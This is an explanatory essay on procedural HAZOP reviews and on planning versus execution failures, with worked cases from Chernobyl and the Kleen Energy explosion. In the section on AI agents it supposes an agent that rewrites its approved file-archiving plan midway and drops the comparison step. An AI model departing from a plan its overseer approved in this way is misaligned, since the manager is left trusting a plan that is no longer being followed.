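# Flawed plans and faulty execution in procedural hazard review

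## What a procedural hazard review does

In a procedural hazard review, a team of people who know the work goes through a written procedure one step at a time and asks what would happen if someone skipped the step or did it wrong. A procedure here means a written sequence of steps that people other than its author will follow more than once, such as instructions for starting up a reactor, refueling a ship at sea, or changing a filter. The best-known version of the review is the procedural HAZOP, which developed in the chemical industry.

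HAZOP stands for "hazard and operability study". Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, define it as a systematic examination of a planned or existing process or operation to find problems that could endanger people or equipment or hinder efficient work. In a series of meetings, a team drawn from several disciplines works through a fixed list of prompts called guide words, such as "more", "reverse" and "part of". The method is qualitative, so the team produces a list of things that could go wrong, each with its causes and the defences against it, usually without probabilities.

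### From pipes to steps

HAZOP began at Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in the early 1960s. According to ASEMS's *HAZOP*, a guide from the UK Ministry of Defence, ICI had looked at how different parts of the company reviewed their plants and concluded that the quality of a review depended too heavily on who sat on the team. It gave the problem to its experts in method study, which questions how people do a job and why they do each part that way. Three people then met three days a week for four months to review the design of a new phenol plant, according to SCI's *Safety first* (2016). *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) dates the start of this work to 1964 and the first trial of the full method to 1968. The method spread outside ICI after an explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant killed 28 people in 1974, and the first public course, held that year, was full.

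Most engineers use "HAZOP" to mean the form that examines equipment. The team works from a drawing that shows every pipe, vessel, valve and instrument, and takes one section at a time. For each section, somebody states the design intent, such as pumping 500 litres of fuel a minute from a tanker to a ship. The team then combines a guide word with a physical quantity to get a deviation, a way in which events could depart from the intent. For example, "no" and "flow" give "no flow". In ASEMS's refuelling example, one cause of no flow is a closed valve on the pump's inlet. The pump runs dry, and may break and leak fuel into the sea. The existing defences are the operators' training and a local stop button, and the team recommends a device that shuts off the pump when it runs dry. The team repeats this process for each cause, guide word and section.

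In the procedural form, the team studies a step instead of a pipe. It states the step's intent, which is what the team understands the step should achieve, and applies the guide words directly to that intent. The international standard for the method, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), covers both forms. It includes a worked study of a horn procedure for a yard where trains are parked, and Primatech (2017) points out that the "part" a team studies under the standard can be a step in a sequence of operations.

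Accounts differ on which form is older. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation (PHA) Required for Non-Routine Modes*, say the procedural form came first and grew out of a simpler exercise at ICI, in which a team asked what would happen if someone skipped each step or performed it wrong. Crawley, a co-author of the Institution of Chemical Engineers' guide to HAZOP, writes that the original aim was to examine a large continuous plant in its steady state. His is the safer account of the first study, because he names the division, the plants and the people, while Bridges and Clark give no source for their version. The two accounts are closer than they look, though, because HAZOP has its roots in method study, which was about how people work. Crawley himself remarks that a much later HAZOP of a written procedure had in some respects returned to those roots.

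The argument for reviewing procedures as well as equipment rests on when accidents happen. Bridges and Clark compiled 47 major process accidents from a 23-year period and found that 66% occurred during start-up, shutdown, online maintenance and other non-routine work, although a continuous plant typically spends 5% of the year or less shut down. They are consultants who teach this kind of review, and they chose the accidents themselves, so the exact share deserves some caution. The pattern is plausible, because during a start-up many of the automatic protections are off or bypassed, the operators are out of practice, and the outcome depends on whether somebody follows a list of instructions correctly.

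### Preparing a session

The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) suggest a team of about five to eight: a chair who knows the method and is independent of the plant, engineers from the relevant disciplines, and people who will run the plant. A secretary records the discussion. Bridges and Clark add that a thorough review of procedures usually needs two operators, one senior and one junior. They don't explain why, but presumably the senior operator knows how the job is really done and the junior one knows how the text reads to someone who has seldom done it.

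The team first agrees on the starting state. If step 1 is "open the feed valve", they need to know whether the vessel is empty or half full and whether the stirrer is running. For batch processes, ASEMS calls for this kind of detail at every step: the state of the equipment, any automatic interlock in force, the condition for moving to the next step, and any timer that raises an alarm if the step takes too long.

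Next the team splits the procedure into single actions. "Open valves A, B and C" is three actions, because someone may open only two of the valves. Bridges and Clark tell teams to skip steps that begin with "check", "ensure" or "verify", because these will turn up anyway as safeguards against errors in other steps.

### The guide words

The team then applies each guide word to each action. Bridges and Clark list seven guide words and an optional eighth, "missing", which dates from the early 1990s.

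| Guide word | Meaning when a team applies it to a step | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Missing (optional) | The written procedure lacks a step or precaution that belongs before this one | Omission |
| Skip | Nobody carries out the intent of the step | Omission |
| Part of | Someone carries out only a portion of the intent, usually where a step holds several actions | Omission |
| More | Someone does too much of what the step specifies, or does it too fast | Commission |
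| Less | Someone does too little of it, or does it too slowly | Commission |
| Out of sequence | Someone performs the step too early | Commission |
| As well as | Someone does the step correctly and also does something else, perhaps a short cut | Commission |
| Other than (or reverse) | Someone operates, reads or adds the wrong thing, or operates the right thing in the wrong way | Commission |

The instructions for mopping a floor might include the step "Add 50 ml of bleach to the bucket of cold water." Under the guideword "skip", the cleaner leaves out the bleach, and the floor looks clean without being disinfected. The cleaner may have been interrupted, or may have assumed that a colleague had already added it. Under "more", the cleaner pours in half a litre, and the fumes and splashes become a hazard. The worst case comes under "as well as", where the cleaner adds the right amount of bleach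 and then a squirt of acidic toilet cleaner, and the mixture gives off chlorine gas. The label on the bottle is a partial safeguard, and a team might recommend keeping the two products in different cupboards.

Keeping deviations, causes and consequences apart takes some practice. Primatech, a firm that sells HAZOP training and software, gives the example of the maintenance step "replace the check valve" (a one-way valve). The guide word "reverse" should yield the deviation "valve fitted backwards", but beginners often write "improper maintenance", which is a cause, or "no flow", which is a consequence. Bridges and Clark want the team to look beyond "operator error" for causes that a manager could fix, such as poor labels on valves or one person doing two jobs at once.

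Applying eight guide words to every action is slow. For less hazardous tasks, or with an experienced leader, Bridges and Clark recommend a short form with two prompts, "step not performed" and "step performed wrong", which together cover the same mistakes as the eight guide words. For the simplest tasks, the team reads the whole procedure without guide words and asks which mistakes could lead to serious harm.

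Their example of a finished worksheet uses the short form. It concerns a refinery unit in which olefins, a family of reactive hydrocarbons, react and give off heat. The procedure covers loss of cooling water, and step 2 is to shut off the olefin feed to both reactors at the flow control valves. Under "step not performed" the team recorded several causes, including a misunderstanding between the control room and the field operator. The possible consequences are a runaway reaction and high pressure. The safeguards include temperature and pressure alarms, a flow reading in the feed line and the chance that the field operator will hear liquid moving through the valve. Another cause was an operator leaving the bypass valve open because the written procedure doesn't mention it. Under "step performed wrong" the team noted that an operator who follows the procedure as written will close the valves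 while the pump is still running, which can damage the pump's seal and start a fire. In practice operators already stopped the pump, which was step 3, before doing step 2, and the team recommended correcting the written order to match.

A review at this level of detail takes weeks. When Phillips rebuilt a polyethylene plant in Pasadena, Texas, after a disaster in 1989, a team met 40 hours a week for two and a half weeks to apply the seven guide words to about 700 steps, or just under nine minutes a step. Bridges and Clark estimate that the short form would have taken less than two weeks with little or no loss of thoroughness, but nobody compared the two.

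In the main table, every word except "missing" draws attention to the person who carries out the step. Haugen and Rausand also list an alternative set, adapted from B. Kirwan, in which most of the words are about the text itself.

| Alternative guide word | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unclear | The wording is confusing or ambiguous |
| Step in wrong place | Following the text leads to actions out of their correct order, or to a failed recovery |
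| Wrong action | The action that the text specifies is incorrect |
| Incorrect information | The text specifies the wrong information to check before acting |
| Step omitted | A step is missing, or the steps are too large and ask too much of the operator |
| Step unsuccessful | The step is likely to fail because of the demands on the operator |
| Interference from others | Other people doing tasks at the same time are likely to affect the work |

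### Plans written by AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as running commands on a computer, filling in web pages, sending messages or operating machines. Most current agents are built on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. The model writes the next action, and ordinary software executes it and returns the result to the model. An agent's plan is a sequence of steps that it proposes for reaching a stated goal in a particular situation.

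Some agents choose each action after seeing the result of the last, but a plan-then-execute system writes a whole plan before carrying it out. Suppose an office manager asks this second kind of system to free up space on a full shared drive. The agent first uses read-only tools to list the folders with their sizes and dates. The model then writes the plan: find the files that nobody has opened for two years, copy them to the archive, compare the copies with the originals, delete the originals, and report the space gained. The software shows the manager the plan and waits for her to approve it, edit it or send it back with a comment. Once she approves it, the system carries out the steps in order. If a command fails or returns something unexpected, the model may write a new plan for the rest of the job, which only some systems submit for approval.

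Reviewers can do a HAZOP on such a plan. Bridges and Clark write that the method works on any procedure, "even a computer program". For instance, if the agent skips the comparison, it may delete originals whose copies are corrupt. A reviewer using the two-question form would quickly find this.

Still, the plan on the manager's screen differs from a plant procedure. Operators may have walked through a plant procedure next to the equipment, and many shifts have usually used it and complained about its problems. The agent has just written the drive plan for this one drive, and nobody has tried it, so the manager can't call in a senior operator who knows that step 3 really goes before step 2. The plan is often only a few lines long and may leave out the starting state and the conditions for moving from one step to the next, which ASEMS would want written down before a study began. And if the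 agent revises the plan halfway through, it is no longer following the plan the manager approved.

The guide words also miss some of the manager's more important doubts. The "last opened" dates may be wrong because a backup program touches every file at night. The legal department may need the old files where they are. She may have wanted a bigger drive. In each case the agent could carry out every step exactly as written and still do damage. This is a planning failure, in which the plan itself is inadequate to its aim, rather than an execution failure, in which an adequate plan is carried out wrongly. Teams in industry do sometimes catch planning failures. The refinery team found two steps in the wrong order, and Crawley mentions a HAZOP that found the original procedure to be dangerous. But a deviation is by definition a departure from the intent of a step, so the team needs an intent that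 it trusts before it can begin. What does a team assume when it measures everything against the steps as written, and does that assumption still hold when the author is an AI agent?

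## Planning failures and execution failures

A review that checks everything against the written steps looks mainly for execution failures, so how much it misses depends on how these are distinguished from planning failures. James Reason, a British psychologist who studied everyday absent-mindedness before industrial accidents, distinguished the two in *Human Error* (1990), and safety specialists in many fields still use his terms.

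### Reason's definitions

The University of New Mexico's training course *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* follows the book in defining an error as any occasion when a planned series of thoughts or actions doesn't produce the intended result and chance doesn't explain the failure. A lucky result doesn't make an error a correct performance. Flight Safety Foundation illustrates this with Reason's example of a golf ball that reaches its target by bouncing off a tree.

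Reason then separates slips and lapses from mistakes. Slips and lapses are failures to carry out or remember a sequence of actions, "regardless of whether or not the plan which guided them was adequate". A slip, such as pressing the wrong button, is usually visible to an onlooker, while a lapse is a failure of memory. Mistakes are failures of judgement "in the selection of an objective or in the specification of the means", according to *Human Error Types*, an entry on the aviation safety site SKYbrary.

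*The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (Reason, 2008) gives medical examples. A physician who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams and writes 5 has made a slip. A nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease has made a mistake, and so has a junior doctor who doesn't know that such patients need an adjustment.

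Reason also offers a test of three questions. Did the person intend to act? If so, did the actions go as planned? If they did, did they achieve the desired outcome? A "no" to the second question means a slip or lapse, and a "no" to the third means a mistake. When someone carries out a bad plan badly, the answer to the second question is "no" before anyone has looked at the plan. Reason's definition of slips allows for this case, but an investigator who stops at the first "no" will record a slip and leave the bad plan in use.

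The US Institute of Medicine adapted the scheme in *To Err Is Human* (1999), its report on patient safety. By its definition, people make an error when they don't complete a planned action as intended or when they use a wrong plan to achieve an aim. *What do family physicians consider an error?*, a study that collects definitions from the medical literature, includes a version that calls the first kind an error of execution and the second an error of planning. The definition doesn't mention harm, so a nurse who gives the wrong pill has made an error even if the patient is unharmed. A surgeon who performs a flawless operation for a disease the patient doesn't have has used a wrong plan.

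### Four combinations

Under these definitions, a written plan is adequate if following it from the real starting state reaches the intended goal without passing through a harmful state. Its execution is faithful if the actions match the plan.

The first test requires a plan to work from the real starting state, which excludes a plan that works only in the situation its author imagined. The "intended goal" is the goal of the person who wants the work done, which may differ from the one the author wrote down. The words about harm go further than Reason's question about outcomes, because a plan to empty a tank into a river can achieve its goal and still cause harm. Conditions vary from one occasion to the next, so the test has to cover those the plan can reasonably be expected to meet. Otherwise, a single lucky run would make a bad plan count as adequate.

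Suppose a clinic has to defrost its vaccine fridge, and the vaccines must stay between 2 and 8 °C. The adequate plan is to move the vaccines to a cool box, switch the fridge off, clean it, switch it back on, wait until its thermometer reads between 2 and 8 °C, and put the vaccines back. The inadequate plan is the same except that staff wait half an hour instead of checking the thermometer, and this fridge takes three hours to cool down.

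| | Actions match the plan | Actions depart from the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Adequate plan** | Success: the vaccines stay cold | Execution failure: the nurse answers the phone and leaves the vaccines on the counter |
| **Inadequate plan** | Planning failure: the nurse puts the vaccines back after half an hour, as written, and they get too warm | Rescue: the nurse sees that the thermometer reads 15 °C and keeps the vaccines in the cool box. Or double failure: the nurse is in a hurry and puts them back after ten minutes |

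An auditor who checks only whether nurses followed the plan would pass a nurse who spoiled the vaccines by following it and reprimand one who saved them by departing from it.

### Good rules and bad rules

Reason addressed this problem in a 1997 book on organisational accidents. *Organizational controls and safety* (Reason, Parker and Lawton, 1998), a journal article, reviewed how companies use procedures to restrict workers to actions the company considers safe and productive. *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* (Reason, 2008) starts from the premise that neither compliance nor violation is good in itself, and sets out 12 kinds of behaviour. Reason asks whether a rule covered the situation, whether it was appropriate, whether the person followed it, whether doing so was psychologically rewarding, and whether the person meant to cause damage or disruption.

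| | People follow the rule | People depart from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Appropriate rule** | Correct compliance, either rewarding or unrewarding (a hard hat on a hot day) | Incorrect but rewarding violation; mistaken circumvention; malicious circumvention (sabotage) |
| **Inappropriate rule** | Mistaken compliance; incorrect but rewarding compliance; malicious compliance (working to rule) | Correct violation, either rewarding or unrewarding |
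| **No rule** | Not applicable | Not applicable: people improvise, correctly or mistakenly |

Reason's example of mistaken compliance is the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil and gas platform in the North Sea. The emergency procedure was to gather near the galley, high up in the accommodation block. More than an hour after the first explosion, a fireball struck that part of the platform, and most of those who had followed the procedure died. Some divers ignored the procedure, climbed down to the bottom of the platform, and used a rope and a ladder to reach a rescue boat. Reason calls this a correct violation.

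Reason says that correctness depends on how accurately a person perceives the hazard, but he does not say what the divers knew about the fire at the time. He also concedes that in war, usually only the outcome of the battle settles whether a general was right to disobey, and a reviewer who examines a plan before anyone has used it has no outcome to go by.

Breaking a bad rule isn't always safe, either. British Rail's rule book forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together. But on some wagons the coupling was too short to connect unless the buffers were squeezed, which happened only at the moment the wagons met. So shunters stood between the wagons, and several died there every year. By the tests above, neither plan was adequate, since following the rule left those wagons uncoupled and breaking it put shunters in the path of the buffers, and the remedy was to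 change the equipment.

Reason reports that bad procedures accounted for nearly 70% of human performance problems in the nuclear industry. He gives no source, and he counts procedures that people couldn't find or that nobody had written as "bad", so plainly wrong steps must account for a smaller share. Hale and Borys, in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, found two views of rules in the research since 1986. The first is that experts set fixed limits from above and management should suppress violations, while the second is that skilled workers build rules and adapt them to the situation. A HAZOP team that treats the written step as the standard is taking the top-down view, even when it includes operators who know better.

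### Where the line is hard to draw

An ambiguous instruction can cause damage even when everyone follows it. Suppose a procedure says "Switch off the heater and the pump if the light is red." One operator switches off the heater immediately and the pump when the light turns red. Another leaves both running until the light turns red. Both interpretations fit the text. Since a procedure exists to guide its readers, it makes sense to ask how a competent reader would interpret it. If such a reader could easily interpret it in the harmful way, the plan is inadequate and its author should fix it. If only a careless reader could, it is an execution failure.

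The prescription for 5 milligrams raises a related problem. The physician made a slip, but the nurse who then gives 5 milligrams carries out the instruction as written, so the physician's execution failure becomes the nurse's bad plan. Calling this a planning failure is therefore not enough without saying whose plan it was.

A plan can also become inadequate after it is written. Suppose that an agent plans on Monday to archive a folder that nobody uses, the manager approves the plan on Tuesday, and a colleague starts saving work there on Wednesday morning. If the agent runs the plan that afternoon, the plan is inadequate, because adequacy is judged by conditions when the work begins. The planner may still be blameless, since blame depends on what the planner could have foreseen. If the colleague instead starts saving work while the agent is halfway through, the useful question is whether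 a reasonable plan would have included a check for this. People who notice that conditions have changed and carry on regardless have made a new decision, so their judgement is in question as well as the planner's.

Whether a failure is one of planning or execution can also depend on the level of detail. "Isolate the pump" is one step in a plant procedure, but for the operator it is a plan with several steps: close the valve on each side, cut the power, and test that the pump is dead. Suppose she doesn't know that a second pipe feeds the pump, and leaves it open. She performed the procedure's step wrongly, which is an execution failure, but she also carried out her own plan as intended, and that plan was wrong, which is a planning failure. Both descriptions are true, so an investigator should state the level, for example by writing that the procedure was adequate but the operator's plan for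 isolating the pump was not.

Reason's account of omissions has the same consequence. He notes that an omission can begin at any of the four stages of carrying out an action: forming the plan, holding the intention in memory, acting, and monitoring progress. The team will find the missing action in every case by using the guide word "skip", but they won't learn from it whether somebody forgot the action or never thought it necessary.

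The question of level matters more when plans are short. In the agent's plan for the shared drive, "Compare the copies with the originals" could mean comparing the contents of every file or only the file names. If the agent compares only names, it will miss corrupt copies. The manager approved a sound plan, and the flaw is one level of detail below the text she read. The less detail a plan gives, the more planning the agent does after she approves it.

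Reason's test is harder to apply to an agent that both writes and carries out its plan, because the test starts from an intention. An investigator can ask a person what he meant to do, but an agent's intention is available mainly as text the model writes in its plan or running notes, and this text may not match what the agent goes on to do. The plan can also change along the way. For example, if the comparison is slow, the agent might write a new plan without it and follow that plan exactly. Its execution would then be faithful to the new plan but skip a step in the plan the manager approved. Reviewers therefore need to fix one version as the standard before they count planning and execution failures in AI agents. Otherwise, every departure can count as a change of plan, which leaves no execution failures to count.

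### Chernobyl: two verdicts on one night

Two official accounts of the Chernobyl accident, published six years apart, divide the events of one night differently between plan and execution.

On 25 and 26 April 1986, the staff of the plant's Unit 4 used a scheduled shutdown to test whether a turbine that was still spinning down could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over if the station lost its electricity supply. The test programme required them to lower the reactor's heat output to between 700 and 1000 megawatts, block the emergency core cooling system so that it wouldn't start by accident, connect four of the main pumps to the turbine's generator, and cut off the steam to the turbine.

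The electricity grid's controller then asked the plant to stop reducing power, so the reactor ran at half power for much of the day. When the reduction resumed that night, output fell to 30 megawatts. To raise it, the crew withdrew most of the control rods, which absorb neutrons and limit the chain reaction, but output reached only 200 megawatts. They went ahead with the test anyway and cut the steam at 1:23:04. An operator pressed the emergency shutdown button 36 seconds later, and within seconds a surge in power destroyed the reactor.

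That August, Soviet experts presented their explanation in Vienna to the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The group's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, named errors and violations of procedure as the major factors and described the violations as wilful. It put most of the blame on the operators but also criticised the plan. Electrical specialists had led the test believing it had no bearing on nuclear safety, the written procedures were poor from a safety point of view, and the station's safety group had not given formal approval.

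The group revised this verdict in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, after two Soviet commissions reported their findings and analysts in several countries modelled the accident again.

| What happened | The group in 1986 | The group in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| The crew blocked the emergency cooling system | A violation, though it played no part in the surge | The test programme required it and the chief engineer had approved it, but leaving it off for so long showed a poor attitude to safety |
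| Power fell to 30 megawatts | Operator error | Recent reports suggest no operator error as such; the cause is unknown |
| The reactor ran below 700 megawatts | Forbidden by the plant's procedures | No such rule existed, though one should have |
| The crew blocked the automatic shutdown that loss of both turbines would trigger | A key violation; this shutdown would have saved the reactor | Normal procedures required the block at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier |
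| Too few control rods remained in the core | A violation | A violation, and a more dangerous one than the group had understood in 1986 |
| The crew began the test at 200 megawatts | A violation of operating procedure | An unapproved change to the test programme, made on the spot |

The biggest change concerned the shutdown system. Each control rod had a length of graphite attached below it, and when the rod was fully withdrawn, 1.25 metres of water lay under the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so an emergency shutdown could at first speed up the chain reaction in the lower part of the core. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had found this in 1983. The designers told other plants that they would restrict the full withdrawal of rods, but never did. In 1992 the group considered the insertion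 of the rods the most likely final step in the disaster, though it added that nobody may ever know for certain.

If that is right, pressing the button was faithful execution. The operator responded as operators do when a reactor is in trouble, and the shutdown system made the trouble worse. Blocking the cooling system was also faithful execution, but of a questionable plan. Starting the test at 200 megawatts is harder to classify. It departed from the test programme but broke no standing rule of the plant, which lacked a rule it needed. Whether the crew's decision counts as a violation depends on whether the investigator judges it against the test programme or the plant's rules.

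The shortage of rods remains a violation, but the operators had little chance of understanding it. They knew there was a minimum and thought it was meant to keep the power evenly spread through the core. Nobody had taught them that falling below it made the reactor less stable. The computer that calculated the current value was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. The group thought the operator probably didn't know the value during the critical part of the test.

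The 1986 verdict was wrong partly because the group couldn't inspect the rules that the operators had supposedly broken. Its statement about the 700-megawatt limit relied on conversations with Soviet experts, who had not mentioned the defect in the rods. On 1 May 1986, five days after the accident, V.P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research centre in Moscow, wrote to its director that the reactor's design, not the operators' actions, had caused the accident. In June a government council nevertheless attributed the accident entirely to errors by personnel, which was easier to do while nobody outside could read the operators' instructions.

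In its 1992 report, the group still called some of the operators' decisions "most ill judged" and criticised the change to the test in some of its harshest language. It wrote that when the crew couldn't reach the planned power, they should have stopped and had any new plan properly evaluated. A 1994 report from CSERIAC, a US centre for ergonomics research, uses "sharp end" for the people who do the work and "blunt end" for the organisations and designers behind them. In those terms, the group moved much of the blame from the sharp end to the blunt end.

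The plant's former deputy chief engineer, who had supervised the test and gone to prison for it, thought even this was wrong. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, an article in the trade magazine NEI, Dyatlov (1995) disputed, among other things, the claim that the cooling water had entered the core too close to boiling. He had an obvious interest in the outcome, but so did the Soviet institutions whose version the group had accepted in 1986.

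Old attributions of error also persist. In 2008, Reason still used the Chernobyl operators as his worst example of mistaken circumvention, a harmful departure from appropriate rules. He added that the test plan had put them in a bind by making violations inevitable, and gave the blocked cooling system as an example. But 16 years earlier, the advisory group had withdrawn its finding that this was a violation. The shortage of control rods fits his category better, although the crew had never learned the main reason for the rule.

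A procedural HAZOP of the test programme might have helped. Applying the guide word "less" to the step that lowers the power would have led the team to ask what happens if the power falls too far. The electrical specialists who led the test could hardly have answered that, so the team would have needed someone who knew how the reactor behaved at low power. Even then, the team would probably have listed the emergency shutdown button as a safeguard.

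## The assumption that the procedure is correct

When a team reviews the step "open the feed valve", it asks what happens if nobody opens the valve, or if someone opens it too far or too early. It seldom asks whether opening the valve is a good idea. Practitioners rarely write out the reasoning behind this, but it goes roughly as follows:

1. If people follow the procedure and the equipment works, the job is safe.
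2. Any harm must therefore come from a departure, in which someone skips a step or does it wrong, or a piece of equipment fails.
3. Other people have already made sure that the procedure is right. Its authors know the plant, operators have walked through the draft, someone has done a job safety analysis, and the law obliges the employer to keep the text accurate.
4. The review can therefore take the written steps as given and look for departures from them.

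The logic is sound, but its factual premises may be false. The procedure may be unsafe even when people follow it, or perhaps nobody outside the review has made sure it is safe. In either case, the team can do its work perfectly and still approve a dangerous procedure.

There is a strong practical case for concentrating on departures from the procedure. Bridges and Clark estimate that workers following a procedure make mistakes more than 1 time in 100. They write that the chance can reach 1 in 10 per task (about one to ten detailed steps) when people are tired, out of practice and in a hurry to restart the plant. At that rate, if a start-up consists of 20 tasks and mistakes are independent, the chance that nobody makes one is about 12% (0.9^20). So a plant has to survive mistakes even if its procedures are perfect. In one chemical complex with more than 3,000 relief valves, engineers resized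 about 3% of them because of accident scenarios that teams had found only by analysing non-routine work. But these figures would be the same whether the written steps were right or wrong.

### How the method treats the text

Bridges and Clark state the assumption openly. They write that the purpose of a hazard evaluation is "to evaluate the accident scenarios if the procedures are not followed", not to ensure that the procedures are accurate and acceptable. They leave accuracy to job safety analysis and other traditional reviews. A job safety analysis lists a job's tasks, the ordinary injuries that could result, such as cuts and burns, and the equipment that protects workers against them.

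Bridges, a consultant, led the Phillips review in Pasadena, according to *Necessity of Performing Hazard Evaluations (PHAs) of Non-normal Modes of Operation* (Bridges and Marshall, 2016). His firm, Process Improvement Institute, offers on its web page *pha of non normal operating modes* to lead such reviews for clients. His rules come from long experience, and he reports no controlled comparisons to support them.

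Regulators, however, describe the work similarly. Bridges and Marshall quote a 1993 training document from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which defines procedure analysis as evaluating the risk of "skipping steps and performing steps wrong". They also quote an audit question from Contra Costa County in California, where a local ordinance requires the largest plants to review their procedures. Auditors there ask whether the company looked for "missed or out of sequence steps" and whether staff are available to do a task as the procedure specifies. Both agencies treat the procedure as the standard and look for ways workers may fail to follow it.

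The assumption that the procedure is correct affects which procedures a team should review. Under Bridges and Clark's rule, the leader first asks whether the procedures are up to date, complete, clear and actually used by operators. If they are more than 80% accurate, the team reviews them step by step. If they are less accurate, the team reviews only the plant's steady running for now, and the company rewrites the procedures before the team returns to them. Adding a general prompt such as "deviations during online maintenance" to the steady-state review is a poor substitute for reviewing the procedures. Bridges and Clark estimate that it finds 10% of the scenarios that can occur in non-routine work.

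Bridges and Clark know that procedures can be bad, but their threshold is hard to apply. It comes from their own firm's 2003 training course, and they don't explain how to measure accuracy. If accuracy means the share of steps that are correct, the procedures in the Phillips review could have had nearly 140 wrong steps out of roughly 700 and still qualified. In the same paper, Bridges and Clark write that a procedure typically needs to be at least 95% accurate to help reduce human error, since people tend to compensate for the remaining 5%. A procedure that is 85% accurate would therefore meet their threshold for review but fall short of the accuracy they say is typically needed to reduce errors.

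Someone also has to check how accurate the text is, most obviously by walking through it in the plant with an operator. Bridges and Clark list this walkthrough among their preparations but mark it as optional, adding that the procedure's writers should have done it when validating the first draft. If the writers didn't, the team may start work without anyone having compared the steps with the equipment.

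The other rule is to skip reviewing steps that begin with "check", "ensure" or "verify", which Bridges and Clark treat as safeguards, like relief valves in a HAZOP of equipment. This saves time and usually loses little, because omitting a check does no harm unless something else has also gone wrong. But the check itself may be wrong. Suppose the clinic's plan for its vaccine fridge said "Verify that the fridge has been on for half an hour." A team following the rule would not review this step, but would list it as the safeguard against putting the vaccines back into a warm fridge. The fridge takes three hours to cool down, so the safeguard is worthless, and the team would miss the only error in the plan.

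### An operation that was dangerous as planned

A job can kill people even when everyone follows the basic plan. On 7 February 2010, workers were clearing debris from new fuel pipes at Kleen Energy, a gas-fired power plant under construction in Middletown, Connecticut. They used a gas blow, which forces natural gas through the pipes at high pressure and releases it, with the debris, into the open air. *Kleen Energy Natural Gas Explosion*, a page from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, describes this as a planned work activity and gives the pressure as about 650 pounds per square inch. The gas reached an ignition source and exploded, killing six workers and injuring at least 50 people.

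The crew had blown 400,000 cubic feet of gas into tight quarters. According to CBS News' *Dangerous Gas Buildup Preceded Ct. Blast*, the CSB's lead investigator said this made an explosive mixture large enough to fill a professional basketball arena. The mixture formed because the method consists of releasing flammable gas, not because of a leak or a valve that someone had forgotten to close.

A procedural HAZOP might or might not have caught this. Suppose the step had read "Blow natural gas through the pipe and vent it outside." Under "skip", the team would note that debris stays in the pipe and may damage the turbine. Under "less", the pressure is too low to move the debris. Under "more", the gas cloud is larger than intended, and under "as well as", somebody is welding nearby. The last two would have made the team discuss the cloud, and a bold member might then have asked why gas was being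 released next to a building where people were working. But the team would more naturally have recommended limiting the amount of gas and banning welding, because a team looking for departures from the procedure treats the planned release as normal.

A defender of the assumption could answer that this gas blow was badly done, and that the same gas released far from people and sparks would have drifted away. The CSB heard a similar argument. TheBigRedGuide's *There have some accidents related to natural gas blows in the past* reports that a board member, Griffon, addressed an objection about how the blow at Kleen Energy was conducted. He was speaking to ASME, the engineering society that publishes a code for power-plant piping, while it considered the CSB's recommendation to prohibit gas blows.

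The location certainly made the explosion worse, but the CSB's *Status change summary Kleen UR2* also records its conclusion that venting natural gas in this manner is inherently unsafe because of the fire and explosion hazards. A crew could have avoided these hazards by cleaning the pipes with something else. In a CSB survey described in TheBigRedGuide's *CSB plans to evolve new fire safey recommendations for the gas industry*, some companies used air, steam, nitrogen, or "pigs", devices that travel through a pipe and scrape it clean.

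The same survey found that natural gas was still the most common choice, used by 37% of respondents. Of the 39 respondents who answered a question about flares, only one reported burning off the gas safely before venting it. CSB's *Pipe Cleaning Practices that Led to Kleen Energy Explosion Are Common* (2010) describes the method as common among gas-fired power generators across the industry. So if a review team had asked an experienced pipe-cleaning crew whether this was the usual way to do the job, the crew would have said yes.

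One explosion can't establish how often a plan is dangerous when people follow it, but it does show that a plan isn't necessarily safe because many competent companies use it.

### Who makes sure that the text is right

If the review team doesn't check the procedure, the plant's safety depends on whoever does. Bridges and Clark themselves explain why a job safety analysis is not enough. Opening a steam valve before a feed valve may be safe for the operator's hands and feet but dangerous for the reactor, since steam without feed can overheat the contents and start a decomposition that gives off heat. A procedure with the valves in this order would pass the analysis. A HAZOP team might catch the error by asking what happens if someone opens the steam valve too early, but only if it thinks to question the written order as well as departures from it.

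The US rule on process safety, 29 CFR 1910.119, covers plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals. The rule, which the government publishes online in eCFR as *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires written operating procedures that give clear instructions for doing the work safely. The employer must review them as often as necessary to make sure that they "reflect current operating practice", and must certify every year that they are current and accurate. The Environmental Protection Agency's parallel rule, also in eCFR, imposes the same duty.

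A procedure can "reflect current operating practice" without being safe, because the requirement is only that the text match what people do. A procedure that accurately described a gas blow would meet it at a plant whose crews always cleaned pipes that way. Other parts of the rule do cover safety. Before a new facility starts up, for example, a review must confirm that its procedures "are in place and are adequate". The same applies after a modification big enough to change the plant's documented safety information. But an old procedure that has been wrong from the beginning triggers no such review.

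The yearly certificate does not guarantee that anyone has reviewed the procedures that year. A consultancy asked OSHA whether an employer that had reviewed an initially accurate set of procedures, and had an effective system for managing changes, could keep certifying them without reviewing them each year. OSHA (1994) said yes, as long as the employer determines that the procedures include those changes and that no other changes have occurred. This answer is reasonable, but the consultancy had assumed that the first version was accurate. If step 7 was wrong from the start, the employer could certify it for 20 years without anyone reading it again.

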